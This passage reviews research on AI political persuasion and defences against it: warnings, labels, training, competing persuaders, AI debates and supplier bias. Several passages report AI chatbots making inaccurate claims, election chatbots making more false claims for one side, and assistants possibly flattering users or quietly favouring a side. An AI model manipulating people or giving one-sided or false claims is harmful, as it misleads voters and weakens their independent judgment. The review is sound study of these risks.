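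*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a politically neutral warning that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that a model may present only one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in political attitudes by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. Also telling participants which side the AI would argue for made no clear difference, and general trust in AI barely changed.

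The true reduction is less certain than that range suggests. When the researchers combined their results in points instead of percentages, the warning removed 2.1 points, only about a quarter of the 8.4 points that unwarned people moved on average. But some of that movement may not have been persuasion, because the AI usually argued against people's first answers, and extreme answers tend to drift back towards the middle anyway. A warning can't prevent that drift, so it may have removed more than a quarter of the movement the AI caused.

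DiGiuseppe and Robison also tested a neutral notice that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and it had no effect. That notice suggests an honest mistake, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warning suggests a motive. This may explain the different results, but the topic probably matters too. In the earlier experiments on conspiracy theories, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no clear difference. "Sponsored" labels and a warning also made no clear difference in the experiment on buying books.

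Longer training might help people choose what to resist. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants learned how language models work by playing the part of one during its training, and AI then persuaded them less. Among people whom AI still persuaded to donate to a good cause, those who had been trained gave about 18% more than those who hadn't. The training may have made people more discerning, or it may only have put off the less enthusiastic donors.

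### Labels and false claims

Governments have proposed labelling AI-written content as a simpler defence. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing.

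The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. Labelling them as AI made a difference of 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of 1.8, so the label could plausibly have removed at most about a fifth of the effect. About 95% of people who saw the label believed it, so the difference wasn't small because people ignored it. Older readers did respond less to messages labelled as AI than to messages labelled as human. The experiment took place in July 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since then.

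Some older studies found that authorship labels matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author. But people can rate an argument poorly and still change their minds because of it. A label also shows who wrote a message but not what the writer wants, which may be why it protects people less than a warning about motives.

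People can't rely on spotting falsehoods either. In the comparison of AI with expert persuaders, participants barely noticed when claims were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues also report that people felt they had learned more when they heard more claims, whether the claims were accurate or not. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so the accuracy of what people hear depends mainly on who builds and instructs the AI.

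### Would distrust grow with use?

People might learn to dismiss AI persuasion if it became common, but general worry about AI doesn't seem to be enough. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* cites a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people were concerned about AI being used to create fake content, yet experiments since then have still found large effects.

Partisan distrust of AI could still grow. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that most participants who weren't warned about political bias in chatbots had no strong opinion about it. Politicians are giving people reasons to form one. Trump has issued an order against what he calls "woke" AI, while some on the left are urging people to cancel ChatGPT. Participants who were warned about bias were also less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again.

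Even if everybody had both kinds of distrust and the 28% and 48% reductions multiplied, a 10-point effect would only shrink to 3.7 points. The protection might also wear off. Participants read the warnings just before a single conversation, and nobody has tested whether the warnings still work after weeks of use. People who distrust one chatbot may switch to another they believe is on their side. That chatbot would have trouble converting opponents, but could still be good at getting its users to vote or donate.

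### When competition reveals the truth

A rival persuader can point out what a listener would miss. In the Bayesian persuasion model, the prosecutor got 60 of 100 defendants convicted when only 30 were guilty. Suppose a defence lawyer who wants acquittals can order tests too. She would examine the 60 implicated defendants and clear the 30 innocent ones. If her tests left a chance that some cleared defendant was guilty, the prosecutor would gain by investigating further. Whenever doubt remains, one of them benefits from resolving it, so the judge eventually learns which defendants are guilty.

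Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, found when competition between persuaders can't make the listener less informed than collusion would, whatever the persuaders want. Each persuader must be able to reveal on its own anything that all of them could reveal together. Otherwise, competition can leave the listener less informed.

In one example, two drug companies can each reveal only how well their own drug works. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if it is more than 50% likely to work well. The table gives one company's share of all patients.

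| | Rival reveals nothing | Rival reveals everything about its drug |
|---|---|---|
| Company reveals nothing | 25% | 40% |
| Company reveals everything about its drug | 20% | 34% |

Each of the two drug companies sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. Yet both companies would sell more if both revealed everything. Patients would learn something if each company could also test the other's drug, because each would publish its rival's failures.

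Election campaigns are closer to this second case, since each can investigate the other's candidate. But Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that the listener receives everybody's information, and that nobody can drown out a rival with useless messages. AI puts both assumptions in doubt. A campaign can't rebut a claim that its opponent's chatbot made in a private conversation. And someone who spends their only spare half hour reading one side's claims has no time to read the other's.

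### Hearing both sides

Wu and Ye (2021) tested the theory on 197 students in a laboratory experiment also called *Competition in Persuasion*. A receiver had to guess whether a hidden ball was red or blue, using signals from a sender who earned money only if the guess was red. Adding a second sender, who earned money if the guess was blue, raised the share of correct guesses from 86% to 93%. In theory, the threat of contradiction should have made the first sender reveal everything, but most first senders didn't. About three quarters of the improvement in information came from what the second sender added, and a quarter came from the first sender revealing more. A rival whose message never reaches the listener may therefore do little to make a persuader reveal more.

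AI debates have had similar benefits. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Either two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, or a single copy argued for a randomly chosen answer.

| What people heard | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Two AIs on opposite sides | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One AI on a random side | 61.4% | 60.0% |

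When a single AI argued for the wrong answer to people who had started with the right one, they kept the right answer only 49% of the time. With two AIs, people changed their answers less often, but their changes were more often improvements.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known scientific subjects in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI made no significant difference. Guessing between the two answers would have got 50%. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote after the debate raised accuracy to 65.3%. The benefit of debate didn't clearly carry over to related questions.

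People may eventually ask their own assistants to judge between rival persuaders, but hearing both sides is not guaranteed to make an assistant a better judge. In the experiments by Carro's team, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop may have been due to chance.

### Cancelling out, division and confusion

Two equally strong opposing campaigns can leave average opinion unchanged in very different ways. If everyone talks with both sides' chatbots, the effects may cancel within each person, who may also learn something. If each chatbot instead moves a different half of the population 5 points toward its side, the average stays the same but the halves end up 10 points further apart. The second outcome won't change who wins an election if both sides gain equal numbers of votes, but it may make the country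 harder to govern.

A persuader may even want a divided public. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that can pay to change public opinion but doesn't know which policy it will want in future. The elite benefits from a closely divided public because a small shift in opinion can then change which side has the majority. In the model, the public becomes divided faster when persuasion is cheaper.

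A rival can't cancel confusion by arguing back. If a company wants the public to give up on understanding whether its product is dangerous, many replies may help it. Wu and Ye cite an experiment in which a legislature didn't learn significantly more from several committees than from one, perhaps because the extra information was confusing. The AI debates didn't have this effect, and the confidence of Rahman's participants matched their accuracy better after a debate than after hearing one AI. But those debates had only two speakers and three rounds, whereas someone online may come across dozens of accounts without knowing who runs them.

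Many people may hear neither a persuader nor its rivals. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will go on consuming little political news even when AI is widespread. That would limit persuasion, but also the corrections rivals could offer.

### When rivals aren't equal

When persuaders compete, the stronger side keeps its advantage. In the expert comparison, AI moved people 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. If a campaign using AI faced one using such debaters, everybody heard both, and the effects simply added up, opinion would still move about 4.6 points towards the AI campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could pass to whoever can get and use the best systems, which may mean the companies, campaigns and governments that already have the most money.

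Equal access wouldn't remove the problem, because both sides might depend on the same supplier. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the supplier could favor one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for. In the August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, four companies' models complied with every request to argue for immigration and against a higher minimum wage, so these suppliers weren't refusing either side on those issues. But a supplier could favor one side without refusing the other. If its model were a tenth less persuasive for one side, a 12.9-point effect would fall to 11.6. Even with around 1,000 conversations in each human group, the expert comparison had margins of error of about 1.5 points, so an outside test of that size could easily miss the difference. Unequal service can also happen by accident, as it did when the election chatbots made more false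 claims for right-wing candidates.

Having many suppliers helps if their biases differ. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a doctor who consults several medical AIs, each of which scores drugs by their benefit to the patient but also favours its sponsor's drug. Suppose drugs A, B and C would do a patient 6, 8 and 5 units of good, and each drug's maker sponsors one AI, which adds 3 units to that drug's score. The AI sponsored by A's maker then wrongly ranks A above B, by 9 to 8. Averaging the three AIs' scores adds 1 unit to every drug, so B correctly comes first with 9, against 7 for A and 6 for C. If all three AIs added 3 units to A instead, A would come first under any weighting of their scores.

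Collina and colleagues prove that a user can do about as well with several biased AIs as with one that fully shares her aims, if she understands how each AI behaves and some weighted mix of their aims comes close to hers. In another version, she tests the AIs and then uses only the one that serves her best, and competition to be chosen again produces a good result. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) similarly finds that competition between two persuaders can be enough to make both fully informative when the listener chooses between them. But real users can't easily test an assistant's political answers, and may prefer an assistant that flatters them.

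The evidence is mixed on whether real models' biases differ enough for users to correct for them by comparing answers. Collina's team found that a weighted mix of models matched human opinions on survey questions better than any single model did. But the best mix always matches at least as well as the best single model, because it can put all the weight on that model. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite research that found language models lean left on American politics. If the leading assistants share that leaning, users can't correct for it by comparing those assistants' answers, although a competitor that leans right could attract people who notice.

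### Could cheap persuasion help small groups?

Hackenburg and colleagues also give reasons why AI could spread power more widely. Small charities and local activists can't afford a team of skilled persuaders. The professional canvassers in their experiments earned £140 an hour, and AI raised more than three times as much money per person. If such skill became cheap, small groups could compete better with rich ones. The public might also become better informed, if the AI's claims were more accurate than the campaigning they replaced and people could absorb them.

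This argument is strongest for groups that already have an audience, such as a charity whose supporters visit its website. Others would still have to pay for one. Chen and colleagues spent $3.68 per conversation when they recruited people through Meta ads that offered no reward. At that rate, 10,000 conversations would cost about $37,000, nearly all of it for advertising. Cheap AI therefore reduces a rich rival's advantage in persuasive skill much more than its advantage in reaching people.

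Suppliers also have limited control over who can use persuasive AI. If every large company refused to serve a group, the group could still download a small open model and train it to persuade about as well as GPT-4o did in August 2024. But it would have to find its own audience, while Google and OpenAI already have hundreds of millions of users.
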